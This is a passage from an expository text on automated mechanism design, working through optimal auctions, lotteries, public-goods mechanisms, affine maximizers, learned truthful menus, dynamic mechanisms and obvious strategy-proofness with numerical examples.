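One test of the method was an auction problem with a known solution. A seller has one item that is worth nothing to her, and two bidders each value it at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. The seller wants to maximize expected revenue, subject to Bayes-Nash truthfulness and ex interim individual rationality. Under the solver's rule, she keeps the item if both bidders report less than 0.5, and otherwise the higher bidder gets it. This is Myerson's optimal auction applied to these five values.

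The minimum price of 0.5 makes sense even with a single bidder. A price of 0.5 sells with probability 0.6 and earns 0.3 on average. A price of 0.75 earns the same, and the other prices earn less. Myerson showed that for bidders like these, the best minimum price doesn't depend on the number of bidders.

With two bidders, Vickrey's auction earns 0.30 on average, and adding a minimum price of 0.5 raises this to 0.47. The optimal auction earns 0.50. The extra 0.03 comes from letting the first bidder win every tie. The second bidder can then win only by bidding a full step higher, and the seller can charge for that step.

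Conitzer is modest about the result, noting that the solver reproduced the auction for one list of values, whereas Myerson derived a formula for any distribution, and that people first had to ask which auction is optimal.

### Auctions of two items

No such formula was known for two items, so the solver's result here was new. In the first example, two bidders each value each of items A and B at 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. The pair is worth the sum of the two values, plus a bonus of 2 if the bidder values both items at 2, which brings the total to 6. The seller again wants to maximize revenue under Bayes-Nash truthfulness.

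In the optimal auction, a bidder with low values for both items never wins anything. If neither bidder values an item highly and at least one has low values for both items, the seller keeps that item. If at least one bidder values both items highly, one such bidder gets both.

The auction's average revenue is 3.9375. The chapter reports 2.6875 for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, but the utilities given in the chapter yield 2.625. If the items always went to whoever valued them most, they would be worth 4.375 on average, so the optimal auction collects 90% of the available value. Of the remaining 0.4375, 0.375 is lost because the auction sometimes withholds items, and the bidders keep 0.0625.

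The seller keeps items back to stop people with high values from reporting low ones, which is also why the greedy arbitrator burned the painting. The first bidder, who wins ties for the pair, pays 5.75 on average if both items are worth 2 to her. That leaves her 0.25, exactly what she could gain by claiming to want only one item.

The second example has three bidders, each of whom values each item at 1 or 3. A bidder may see the items as complements, which adds 20% of the less valuable item's value to the pair, or as partial substitutes, which subtracts the same amount. Each bidder therefore has eight possible types, giving 512 type profiles. The problem took 5.90 seconds to solve, and the resulting auction earns 5.434.

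The auction's table is too large to print, but parts of it are easy to interpret. When one bidder values both items highly and the other two each want a different item, the first bidder gets both if they are complements for her. Otherwise, the other two get one each. The rule also uses lotteries for some profiles, though the best deterministic auction earns the same 5.434.

### A lottery that earns more

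Since lotteries had made no difference to revenue in these examples, one might conjecture that a seller of several items never needs them. Conitzer and Sandholm refuted this with one bidder and two items. The bidder has one of three types:

| Type | Probability | Worth of A alone | Worth of B alone | Worth of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
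| Flexible | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The seller would like to charge the first two types 1 and the flexible type 0.75. Without lotteries this is impossible, because if the flexible type can buy A for 0.75, so can the type that wants A, and the same goes for B. The best deterministic rule sells one item for 0.75 and the other for 1, which earns 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.825.

In the solver's mechanism, the flexible type pays 0.75 for a lottery that gives item A with probability 75% and item B with probability 25%. A buyer who wants A gains nothing by taking this offer, since a 75% chance of A is worth exactly 0.75 to them. The seller now collects every type's full value, 0.9 on average. A fair coin would raise the same revenue, and a buyer who wants A would lose by pretending to be flexible.

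This counterexample settles the conjecture, but the difference in revenue is only about 8%. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, bounded the loss for a different kind of buyer, whose values for the items are independent and add up. The seller can avoid lotteries and complicated menus by either pricing each item separately or selling everything as one bundle. The better of these two schemes always earns at least 40% of the optimal revenue, but in some cases it earns less than half.

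### Paying for a bridge

The solver's other main application was *public goods*, which benefit everyone once they exist. Suppose Ana and Ben can build a bridge that costs 6, and their payments must cover the cost. The bridge is worth 10 to Ana with probability 0.6, and otherwise 1. It is worth 11 to Ben with probability 0.4, and otherwise 2. The bridge is worth building unless both values are low, but Ana and Ben each have a reason to report a low value and let the other pay.

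Conitzer and Sandholm asked for the most efficient mechanism in which neither participant ever pays more than the bridge is worth to them, counting any money collected beyond the cost as a loss. These are the solver's answers for the two forms of truthfulness, with Ana's payment first:

| Ana's value | Ben's value | Probability | Dominant strategies | Bayes-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.24 | Don't build | Don't build |
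| Low | High | 0.16 | Build with probability 2/3; expected payments 0.67 and 3.33 | Build; 0 and 6 |
| High | Low | 0.36 | Build; 4 and 2 | Build; 4 and 2 |
| High | High | 0.24 | Build; 4 and 2 | Build; 0.67 and 5.33 |

The 2/3 follows from the constraints. When Ana's value is high, the bridge gets built whatever Ben reports, so he can't be charged more for a high report than for a low one. He will pay at most 2 when his value is low, which leaves Ana to pay 4 and keeps her gain at 6. Now suppose Ben's value is high and Ana pretends that hers is low. If the bridge is then built with probability $x$, she pays at most $x$ and gains at least $10x - x = 9x$. Lying must not gain her more than honesty does, so $9x \le 6$ and $x$ can't exceed 2/3.

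With Bayes-Nash truthfulness, the mechanism is acceptable to everyone, the bridge is built exactly when it should be, and the payments exactly cover its cost. A general theorem about public goods shows that no mechanism can have all these properties in every setting, even when truthfulness is required only in this weak sense. Expected welfare for the bridge is 6.72, compared with 6.40 under dominant strategies.

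In a harder version, a boat costs 1 and a bridge costs 2. The best mechanism under dominant strategies sometimes builds nothing, even though one participant would gain 2 from the boat.

### What it means to get around an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem of this kind proves that some settings in a class have no mechanism with all the desired properties, but not how many. When Sandholm writes that the method can "circumvent seminal economic impossibility results", he means that the particular setting at hand may still have such a mechanism.

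The obvious objection is that the theorem is untouched and the success depends on the prior. The bridge example shows how much. Let $p$ be the probability that Ana's value is high and $q$ the probability that Ben's is. If the bridge is built whenever it should be, the most that truthful, willing participants can pay on average is $12p + 12q - 21pq$, and the average cost is $6(p + q - pq)$. The payments can cover the cost only if

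$$\frac1p + \frac1q \;\ge\; 2.5.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.4$, the left side is about 4.17, and the payments can more than cover the cost. If both probabilities were 0.9, the left side would be about 2.22. Ana and Ben would each be confident that the other wanted the bridge enough to pay for it, so each would have to be charged less to stay honest. They could then pay at most 4.59 on average towards an average cost of 5.94, so no optimizer could find a mechanism that covers the cost.

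The solver's own mechanism fails well before that point. When Ben's value is high, he is indifferent between honesty and lying at $p = 0.6$, so if he thinks Ana is slightly more likely to have a high value, he will report a low one. This weakness can be avoided by having Ana pay 4 and Ben pay 2 when both values are high, as in the dominant-strategy version. The bridge is still built in all the right cases, and honesty is best for Ben whatever he believes about Ana, and best for Ana as long as she thinks $q$ is at most 0.6. Both versions are optimal for the stated objective, so optimizing it does not favor the safer one.

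Using a short list of types can also make an impossibility disappear. In *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, Othman and Sandholm used automated mechanism design to test the similar theorem about trade between one buyer and one seller. The impossibility often did not hold with realistic lists of discrete values. It generally returned with large numbers of possible values, although the subsidy needed to overcome it was small. A mechanism that avoids the impossibility is therefore a real solution if people's values fall into a few separate groups, but it may be an artefact if the designer has rounded a continuous range.

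### From one setting to a theorem

A single computed example can refute a general conjecture, as the lottery did, but establishing a theorem for a whole class requires someone to find a pattern in the computed mechanisms and prove that it holds throughout the class.

Hashimoto, Kuwahara and Nonaka (2025), in *Selling Multiple Items to a Unit-Demand Buyer via Automated Mechanism Design*, did this for a buyer who can use only one item, such as a traveller choosing a hotel room. They began with RochetNet, a neural network that learns a truthful menu of lotteries and prices for a single buyer. In tests with two or three items and a few different value distributions, the learned menu always sold an item when the buyer's highest value passed a threshold, which suggested charging the same price for every item.

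Suppose there are two items whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let $t$ be the buyer's value for their favourite. At price $p$, the buyer buys if $t \ge p$, which happens with probability $1 - p^2$, so the seller earns $p(1-p^2)$ on average. The best price is $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.577, which earns about 0.385.

To show that no menu of lotteries earns more, the researchers used duality, as in the proof that 5.5 was the maximum in the earlier three-outcome example. With continuous values, the multipliers become functions of the buyer's values, and the integral of one of these functions, $z$, is an upper bound on the revenue of every truthful mechanism. The researchers approximated the best such functions in two ways, with a linear program on a grid and with neural networks. The resulting surfaces had shapes simple enough to suggest exact formulas. For two uniform items,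 the formula is

$$z = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{3t - 1/t}{2}\right).$$

This is positive only when $t$ is above $1/\sqrt3$. Since $t$ has density $2t$, the bound is

$$\int_{1/\sqrt3}^{1} 2t\cdot\frac{3t-1/t}{2}\,dt \;=\; \int_{1/\sqrt3}^{1} (3t^2-1)\,dt \;=\; \frac{2}{3\sqrt3} \;\approx\; 0.385,$$

exactly what the single price earns.

The general theorem covers any number of items, where the probability that item $j$'s value is below $x$ is $x^{\alpha_j}$ for some positive $\alpha_j$. The optimal price for every item is $(A+1)^{-1/A}$, where $A$ is the sum of the $\alpha_j$. It is surprising that one price is best even when some items tend to be worth much more than others, but when the $\alpha_j$ are whole numbers, it follows from the uniform case. For example, a single price is optimal for four uniform items. Requiring the seller to offer the first three together can't increase revenue,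 and the single price already meets that requirement, so that price remains optimal. The highest of three uniform values is below $x$ with probability $x^3$, so the seller effectively has two items, with $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$. For other values of $\alpha_j$, the proof needs the dual functions.

A second theorem concerns values distributed uniformly between $c$ and $c+1$. A single price is optimal if and only if $c$ is at most a threshold, which is 1 for two items, about 1.31 for three and about 1.57 for four. A learned menu for three items with $c = 1$ fitted this pattern, but experiments alone could not have established the exact threshold.

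Hashimoto and his colleagues concede that people might have found such a simple mechanism without a computer. A single price is easy to guess. The computer was probably more useful for finding the dual functions, which are harder to guess and are used to prove that the guessed mechanism is correct.

The approach had a precedent in 2019 work on two items by Weiran Shen and colleagues. According to *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022), they used duality to prove that some of their learned auctions were optimal, including a few that were previously unknown. *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* used RochetNet to test a conjecture that in certain two-item settings the buyers who gain nothing form a pentagon when their values are plotted. The learned menus agreed, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

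### Several bidders

The unit-demand theorems cover only one buyer. Researchers have recently found exact formulas for a case with competing bidders that is close to the solver's first two-item auction, in which every value is either low or high.

Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, treat the multipliers as a flow. A positive multiplier on the constraint that stops type X from claiming to be type Y represents flow from X to Y. Any valid flow gives each item a *virtual value* for each type, which is the item's value minus an adjustment for the discount that better types would need to stay honest. The flow also suggests an auction that gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, as long as that value isn't negative. If this auction is truthful and acceptable to the bidders, it is optimal. They found their flows by trial and error,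 guided by symmetry, and obtained optimal Bayes-Nash auctions for any number of similar bidders and items.

Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, did the same for dominant strategies. Let $a$ be the low value, $b$ the high value and $q$ the probability of a high one. Items that somebody reports as high are easy to sell, at price $b$ or as part of a larger purchase. The hard decision concerns the $c$ items that everyone reports as low. Rank the bidders by $r$, the number of items that only they report as high. The top bidder gets all $c$ of these items if

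$$a - (b-a)\,\frac{\Pr[R>r]}{c\,\Pr[R=r]} \;>\; 0,$$

where $R$ is the number of high values among $c+r$ items. Otherwise the seller keeps them.

The solver's first two-item example, without the bonus for winning both items, fits this formula with $a=1$, $b=2$ and $q=0.5$. If both bidders report two low values, the expression is −0.5 and the seller keeps both items. If one bidder reports a high value only for A and the other reports two low values, the expression is 0.5, so the first bidder gets both items and pays 3 for the pair. The auction earns 3.125 on average, compared with 2.5 for the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Liu and colleagues proved that lotteries can't improve on it, for any number of bidders and items.

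They also proved that such formulas can't be extended much further. If the number of possible values isn't fixed, finding the optimal auction is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP-complete problem, even with a single buyer or only two items. In their hard cases with a single buyer, the optimal mechanism just sells all the items as one bundle at one of two known prices, and the only hard part is working out which price earns more.

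Where there is no formula, a computed bound can still limit how much improvement is possible. For two items with independent, uniform values, *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* gives upper bounds on revenue. The best known truthful auctions come within 1.8% of the bound for two bidders and 3.7% for three. The bounds are computed on a finite grid but also hold for every value between grid points. The method rounds each real value up to a grid point and copies that point's multipliers to every value that rounds to it. The differences between types stay the same, so the virtual values can only fall, and the bound remains valid. For other distributions, the bound needs a correction that shrinks as the grid gets finer.

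### Proofs found with AI

In 2026, AI models began to do more of the work of turning examples into theorems. For *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026), OpenAI's Codex searched numerically for cases in which a known trading mechanism performs badly, then inferred formulas from them. The researchers identified the pattern behind the formulas, and GPT helped them prove the result. The steps were much the same as in the unit-demand paper, but the aim was to find weaknesses in an existing mechanism rather than to design a new one.

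AI can also prove a general result directly. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) presents a short proof, found by a model, that the best truthful mechanism achieves at least half of the ideal gains from trade. The researchers had given the model their notes, conjectures and partial proofs, and they then spent weeks digesting its argument and exploring how far it extends. In a case study in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google's model extended a version of the revelation principle, previously proved only for bids that are fractions, to all real numbers. It also offered, unasked, to extend a second theorem from the paper that proved the original version.

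## Restricting the search to simple mechanisms

"Simple" can mean several things in the common claim that automated mechanism design works only for simple mechanisms. The setting may be small, with few participants and few types. The procedure may be one-shot, with everyone reporting a type once. The mechanism may belong to a family described by a few numbers, such as auctions with a minimum price. Or the rules may be easy for participants to understand.

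These properties don't always occur together. For example, an optimal table for two participants can be very hard to understand, and an auction with a thousand bidders can have only one adjustable number.

The limit on size is the only restriction that Conitzer and Sandholm's method can't avoid, because its table needs an entry for every type profile. One-shot reporting is a choice justified by the revelation principle. Researchers can also choose to search only a family of mechanisms, usually to escape the limit on size. Curry and colleagues' survey, *Automated Mechanism Design*, divides the field into linear programming, learning from samples and deep learning. Linear programming can fill in the whole table, while the other two approaches mostly adjust the parameters of a family. The optimization doesn't consider whether people can understand the rules unless the designer adds that.

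### Families that are truthful by construction

If every mechanism in a family is truthful, the optimizer needs no truthfulness constraints and can simply look for the best parameters. The best-known family of this kind generalizes the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Its members are called *affine maximizers*, and Anton Likhodedov and Sandholm began searching it for high-revenue auctions in 2004. The designer gives each participant $i$ a positive weight $w_i$ and each outcome $o$ a bonus $\lambda(o)$, which may be negative. As Balcan and colleagues set it out, the mechanism chooses

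$$o^* = \arg\max_o \Big(\sum_j w_j v_j(o) + \lambda(o)\Big)$$

and charges participant $i$

$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{w_i}\Big[\max_o\Big(\sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(o) + \lambda(o)\Big) - \sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(o^*) - \lambda(o^*)\Big].$$

Honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, except that the sum being maximized includes the weights and bonuses.

Suppose a seller has one item, which Ana values at 0.75 and Ben at 0.25. Both weights are 1, and the only bonus is 0.5 for not selling. Selling to Ana scores 0.75, selling to Ben 0.25 and not selling 0.5, so Ana wins. Without her, the best score would be 0.5. Ben gets nothing and the chosen outcome has no bonus, so nothing is subtracted and Ana pays 0.5. In Vickrey's auction she would pay 0.25. If Ben's value were 0.6, she would pay 0.6, and if both values were below 0.5, the seller would keep the item.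 The bonus acts as a reserve price. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, this reserve raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

A weight multiplies a bidder's bid before the bids are compared. If Ben's weight is 2 and there are no bonuses, his 0.25 counts as 0.5, so Ana still wins but again pays 0.5. If his value were 0.4, it would count as 0.8 and he would win, paying 0.375, the lowest bid that could have beaten Ana's. The seller can charge a strong bidder more this way but sometimes sells to the weaker one.

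With several items, a bonus can make bidders compete even when they want different things. Suppose Ana values item A at 5 and item B at 1, while Ben values A at 1 and B at 5. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism sells each bidder their favourite item for 1, so the seller earns 2. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 to the score of any outcome in which one bidder gets both items. Those outcomes score 9, so the mechanism still splits the items, which scores 10. But without Ana, Ben would get both items for a score of 9, and he gets only 5 from the split, so Ana pays the difference of 4. Ben pays 4 for the same reason, and revenue rises to 8. With a bonus above 4, revenue would be only 6, because one bidder would win both items and pay 6.

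Like the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, every affine maximizer is truthful for any valuations, and no honest participant with non-negative values loses by taking part. However, restricting the search to affine maximizers may reduce the designer's revenue. For one item, Myerson's optimal auction is an affine maximizer if each bidder's virtual value is a straight-line function of their value, as it is for uniform distributions. If the functions are curved and differ between bidders, the optimal auction is generally not an affine maximizer.

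In some settings, the restriction excludes no deterministic truthful mechanisms. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and participants may value them in any way, affine maximizers are the only deterministic mechanisms with payments that are truthful in dominant strategies. This theorem doesn't apply to auctions, because bidders normally care only about what they win themselves. Even so, Balcan and colleagues cite a result by Lavi and others that, under certain natural assumptions, every truthful auction for bundles is almost an affine maximizer.

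### How much data a family needs

An affine maximizer needs a bonus for each possible allocation, and the earlier auction of ten items to three bidders has more than a million allocations. Researchers have therefore defined smaller families of affine maximizers. The table shows how many numbers the designer has to set for that auction, and how the required data grow with the number of bidders $n$ and items $m$.

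| Family | What the designer sets | Numbers to set | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine maximizers | A weight per bidder, a bonus per allocation | 1,048,579 | At least in proportion to $n^m$ |
| Virtual valuation auctions | A weight per bidder, a bonus for each bidder and bundle | 3,075 | At least in proportion to $2^m$ |
| Mixed bundling with reserve prices | One bonus for selling everything to one bidder, a reserve price per item | 11 | At most in proportion to $m^3 \log n$ |
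| Mixed bundling | Only the bonus for selling everything to one bidder | 1 | No direct dependence on $n$ or $m$ |

The last column comes from the sample-size bounds of Balcan and colleagues. With enough samples, every auction in the family has, with high probability, an average revenue on the sample within $\epsilon$ of its true expected revenue. The auction that does best on the sample then has expected revenue within $2\epsilon$ of the best in the family. The guarantee covers any search algorithm, but if the algorithm finds only a nearly optimal auction on the sample, the shortfall adds to the error. In every family, the required sample size also grows with the largest possible revenue and the precision the designer wants.

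With ten bidders and ten items, $n^m$ is ten billion, so no realistic sample can support the guarantee for all affine maximizers. A designer with a few thousand records might do better with mixed bundling. Its best auction may earn less than the best affine maximizer, but fewer of its auctions will look good by luck. Too little data makes the revenue forecast unreliable but doesn't affect truthfulness, which holds for every auction in both families.

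Writing out the prior instead is worse. Ten items form 1,024 bundles, so a bidder who might value each bundle at one of two amounts has $2^{1024}$ possible types.

### Checking what the restriction costs

A much better mechanism may exist outside the chosen family. In *Computationally Feasible Automated Mechanism Design* (2010), Mingyu Guo and Conitzer address this by having the designer choose a family with adjustable parameters, optimize within it, and then analyse how far the result falls short of the best mechanism overall. In *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* (2010), Guo applied this method to three problems: returning Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments to the participants, allocating items without payments, and stopping bidders from gaining by using several names.

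The first of these problems can be worked out by hand for four people who want an item to go to whoever values it most, with as little money as possible leaving the group. Vickrey's auction collects the second-highest bid. A rebate that depends only on other people's bids doesn't affect anyone's incentives, so suppose each person receives $c_2$ times the second-highest of the other three bids plus $c_3$ times the third-highest. The highest can't count, because it may be arbitrarily large compared with the money collected. If the bids in descending order are $b_1$ to $b_4$, the rebates total

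$$2c_2b_2 + (2c_2+c_3)b_3 + 3c_3b_4.$$

This must never exceed $b_2$, and the designer wants to guarantee the largest possible share of $b_2$. Because the expression is linear, only three extreme cases matter. If $b_3$ and $b_4$ are zero, the share is $2c_2$. If $b_3$ equals $b_2$ and $b_4$ is zero, it is $4c_2+c_3$. If all three are equal, it is $4c_2+4c_3$. A linear program with two unknowns then gives $c_2 = 2/7$ and $c_3 = -1/7$, which always returns at least 4/7 of the money, or 57%. A simpler rule, which gives each bidder a quarter of the second-highest bid among the others, guarantees only half.

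The optimized rule has the better guarantee, but the simpler rule can return more for some sets of bids. For bids of 70, 50, 20 and 10, the simpler rule returns 35 of the 50 collected, while the optimized rule returns about 33.

This linear program has one unknown for each rank in the list of bids, rather than one for each type profile, and it needs no finite list of types. Guo also shows that no other way of returning the payments guarantees a larger share than linear rebates do. However, when there are several identical units, giving up the efficient allocation by sometimes discarding some of them can leave the participants with more in total.

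### Learned menus that are exactly truthful

Neural networks provide much larger families, but many are only approximately truthful, which can inflate their revenue. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* tests a case with two bidders and two items, where each bidder values each item at 7 with probability 0.7 and at 3 otherwise. The best truthful auction earns 12.74, which the seller can get by charging 7 for each item. RegretNet, a network trained to keep the gains from lying small, appears to earn 12.81, but the seller gets the extra 0.07 only if bidders tell the truth even when they could gain by lying.

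Menus, which made the single-participant search easier, also avoid this problem. Each option now consists of a price and chances of winning the items. If a bidder's menu depends only on the other bidders' reports, lying cannot get the bidder a better option from that menu. But two bidders may pick options that include the same item.

Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024) solved this for several bidders and items in *GemNet*. During training, a penalty discourages menus that would allocate the same item twice. Afterwards, a mixed integer program repairs the remaining conflicts on a grid of possible values. According to *BundleFlow* (2025), the program changes the prices at each grid point until each bidder's best compatible option beats every other option by a safety margin. Values between grid points are close to some grid point, so a large enough margin ensures that the choices stay compatible for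 those values too.

The resulting auctions are truthful in dominant strategies for all values, not only those on the grid. For two bidders and two items with values uniform between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues report revenue of 0.878, compared with 0.833 from selling the items in two separate Myerson auctions. Training is not guaranteed to find the best menus, but the bound described earlier shows that revenue in this case is within about 2% of the optimum. In a five-bidder test where the optimal revenue is 7.984, GemNet earned 7.983.

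The repair step is the bottleneck. A grid with ten points per value has 10,000 points for two bidders and two items, but $10^{15}$ for three bidders and five items. *BundleFlow* produces menus for a buyer who may value any combination of items, but only for one buyer at a time. Extending it to several bidders depends on reducing the computation needed for the repair.

Some settings allow other ways to guarantee truthfulness. *MenuNet* (2026) uses menus in matching markets, which assign people to places, and allows flexible quotas. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) considers bidders who each want one unit and whose values are correlated. In such auctions, if a higher bid never reduces a bidder's chance of winning, Myerson's formula gives payments that make the auction truthful. If the allocation is not random, the winner pays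 the lowest bid that would still have won.

The researchers keep the allocation network small enough for a mixed integer program to check this condition for every possible bid, and they repair the network where the condition fails. A second network, which estimates payments during training, can be any size because they discard it afterward. The small allocation network limits which auctions the method can represent, so requiring exact truthfulness may again reduce revenue.

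### Why the revelation principle can fail in a family

All these families contain only truthful mechanisms, unlike many that arise in practice. A government may be able to change a tax rate but not replace the tax system, and an auction house may insist on its usual format. *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik and Reeves, 2007) gives the simplest example. If the only permitted mechanism is an auction in which the winner pays their own bid, no truthful mechanism is available. The revelation principle guarantees that an equivalent truthful mechanism exists, but not that it belongs to the family.

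In *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, Daniel Reeves and Michael Wellman show that requiring truthfulness within a restricted family can lead to a worse mechanism. In their example, two people must decide who gets something only one can have, such as the larger bedroom in a shared flat. Both submit bids, and the higher bidder gets it and pays the other $h$ times the winning bid plus $k$ times the losing bid. The designer chooses only $h$ and $k$, both between 0 and 1.

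If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the only truthful rule in the family has $h = 1/3$ and $k = 0$. The winner then gains 4/9 on average and the loser 2/9, a gap of 2/9. With $h = 0$ and $k = 1$, the winner pays the loser's bid, and in equilibrium someone with value $t$ bids $t/3 + 1/6$ rather than $t$. The winner now gains 7/18 on average and the loser 5/18, which halves the gap to 1/9, the smallest that any rule in the family achieves.

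This equilibrium has a truthful equivalent, in which people report their values and the winner pays a third of the loser's value plus 1/6. The family doesn't include this equivalent because the family's compensation formula has no constant term. If the designer could add a constant, the truthful rule would be just as fair.

When a family includes untruthful mechanisms, the designer has to predict how people will play each one. Vorobeychik and colleagues' program proposes parameters, computes an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium, scores the result and then tries other parameters. Its equilibrium solver handles only two participants with piecewise linear payoffs, but each can have infinitely many types and bids. Evolutionary search over market rules uses a similar loop of proposing and scoring.

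The program found the fairest compensation rule from every starting point tested, but it did less well on harder problems. In a standard single-item auction, the auction it found earned about 0.30, compared with 1/3 for the best truthful auction in the same family. Myerson's auction with a reserve price, which is outside this family, would earn 5/12.

Another test involved spiteful bidders, who lose utility when their rival gains. Vickrey's auction isn't truthful for such bidders. In the version tested, a bidder who doesn't value the item at all bids 0.22 to make the rival pay more. A search for maximum revenue found a mechanism with revenue of 0.44, but a search for a mixture of revenue and welfare found one with revenue of 0.52, so the first search had not found the maximum.

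When the search is restricted to simple mechanisms, the result is no longer guaranteed to be optimal, and honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. The designer instead relies on the prediction that people will play the computed equilibrium, which is plausible if the designer can recommend it to them.

Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, replace the equilibrium solver with a neural network trained in advance to predict equilibria. A second network designs the rules, and training improves it by calculating how small changes in payoffs would change the predicted behaviour. A single trained design network handles games with two to sixteen actions per player, for tasks such as scheduling jobs on machines. The equilibria are approximate, and the method assumes that a coordinator can recommend actions to the players.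 When a game has several equilibria, the method selects the most random one. The games have known payoffs, so the method doesn't yet handle private types.

### Costs of asking for everything at once

The revelation principle doesn't account for the work of computing the outcome, or for the effort of reporting types. Sandholm, summarizing his and Conitzer's *Computational Criticisms of the Revelation Principle*, writes that in some settings, running the best truthful mechanism requires the organizer to solve an NP-complete problem. Another mechanism, in which participants don't report truthfully, leaves that problem to one of the participants. The two mechanisms do equally well if everyone has unlimited computing power. The organizer does worse if it can't solve the problem in the truthful mechanism, but if the participant can't solve it in the other mechanism, the organizer does better than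 the best truthful mechanism would allow.

These settings were constructed to prove a point, and Sandholm leaves open whether similar ones arise in practice. He gives a more ordinary example of the same weakness, in which participants have to work out their own types. A trucking company that bids for a delivery must plan its routes with and without the new job, and both planning problems are hard.

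Even Vickrey's auction loses its dominant strategy if bidders must pay to learn their own values. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to Ana if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake. Both are equally likely, and an expert charges 10 to tell her which it is. If Ben bids 5, Ana should bid 50 without asking the expert, which earns her 45 on average instead of 37.5. If Ben bids 50, she should ask, which earns her 15 on average instead of 0. Whether she should ask therefore depends on Ben's bid, which she doesn't know.

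#### Asking in stages

A multistage mechanism can avoid some of this work by collecting only information that might change the result. In the bridge example, the best dominant-strategy mechanism builds the bridge whenever Ana's value is high, and the payments are then 4 and 2 whatever Ben reports. The designer can therefore ask Ana first and ask Ben only if her value is low. Since her value is high with probability 0.6, this takes 1.4 questions on average instead of 2. According to Sandholm, the reduction in communication is exponential in some settings.

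Sandholm, Conitzer and Craig Boutilier studied how to automate this in 2007. Zhang and Conitzer explain in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) that the aim was to reduce communication by carrying out a one-shot mechanism through several rounds of questions.

However, the questions can reveal information. When Ben is asked about the bridge, he can infer that Ana's value is low. This does no harm under dominant strategies, because honesty is best for him whatever she reported. But in the Bayes-Nash version, if Ben learned that Ana had reported a high value, he would report a low one and pay 2 instead of 5.33, since the bridge would be built anyway. A designer who wants to ask in stages therefore needs either dominant-strategy truthfulness or control over what each question reveals.

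#### Repairing a manipulable rule

Conitzer and Sandholm proposed *incremental* mechanism design in 2007. The designer starts with a rule that would be ideal if everyone were honest, finds a profitable lie, changes the rule to remove it and repeats. In the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C, a mild participant can gain 1 under the ideal rule by claiming to be keen, so the designer must replace C with something worth at least 1 to the mild type. A and B both qualify, and B is better for welfare. With B, the rule is truthful and yields 5, the most any deterministic mechanism can achieve here. Giving the mild type the outcome they were lying to get would make the rule always choose A and yield only 4.5.

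In larger problems, one repair may create new reasons to lie, and the final rule is not guaranteed to be optimal. But the designer can stop at any point and have a usable rule. Stopping early leaves some profitable lies, though participants may not find them. Starting from naive rules, versions of the procedure produce the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism and a plurality vote followed by a runoff.

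### Repeated interaction

Some problems can't be reduced to one report because the private information changes over time. Zhang and Conitzer describe a company that manages a research group using the group's annual reports on its progress and need for staff. The company wants to reward progress and allow hiring only when necessary, but the group may exaggerate its progress or its need. Each decision also affects what the group can achieve the following year.

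For a single participant and a fixed number of periods, they find an optimal mechanism, with or without payments, using a linear program much like the one for the one-shot case. The time needed is polynomial in the numbers of possible situations and actions. But the table now needs an entry for every possible history. If the group's report has six possible values and the company has four possible responses, there are about two million combinations of past events and current report in the fifth year, and about 16 trillion in the tenth.

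If the number of periods can be large, even guaranteeing slightly more than 7/8 of the best achievable result is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems).

A mechanism that depends only on the current report and date is simpler, but it can perform arbitrarily worse than one that also uses past reports, because the company can't reward honesty later if its decisions don't depend on what the group said earlier. In ordinary planning problems without strategic behaviour, the same restriction loses nothing. Finding a good mechanism of this restricted kind is also NP-hard. The problem is much easier if the participant cares only about the current period, as when a different person reports each year. The only history an optimal mechanism then needs is the previous situation and action, and the computing time grows in proportion to the number of periods.

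### Rules whose honesty is obvious

Sandholm anticipated the objection that computed mechanisms are long and unintuitive. He replied that participants don't need to understand the whole mechanism, only that their best strategy is to take part and tell the truth. This answer works well for software agents and for people who trust the designer or an independent check, such as a machine-checked proof. It works less well for people who have to see for themselves that lying won't help them. Balcan and colleagues exclude lotteries from their auctions partly because bidders and auctioneers find lotteries harder to understand.

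In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed *obvious strategy-proofness*, a precise standard for rules that people can understand. Honesty is obviously best if, at the point where an honest participant and a liar would first act differently, the worst result that can follow from honesty is at least as good as the best result that can follow from the lie.

Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. If Ana honestly bids 70, at worst she loses and gains nothing. If she bids 80, at best Ben bids 0 and she gets the painting for free. To see that bidding 80 is still a mistake, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid Ben might make.

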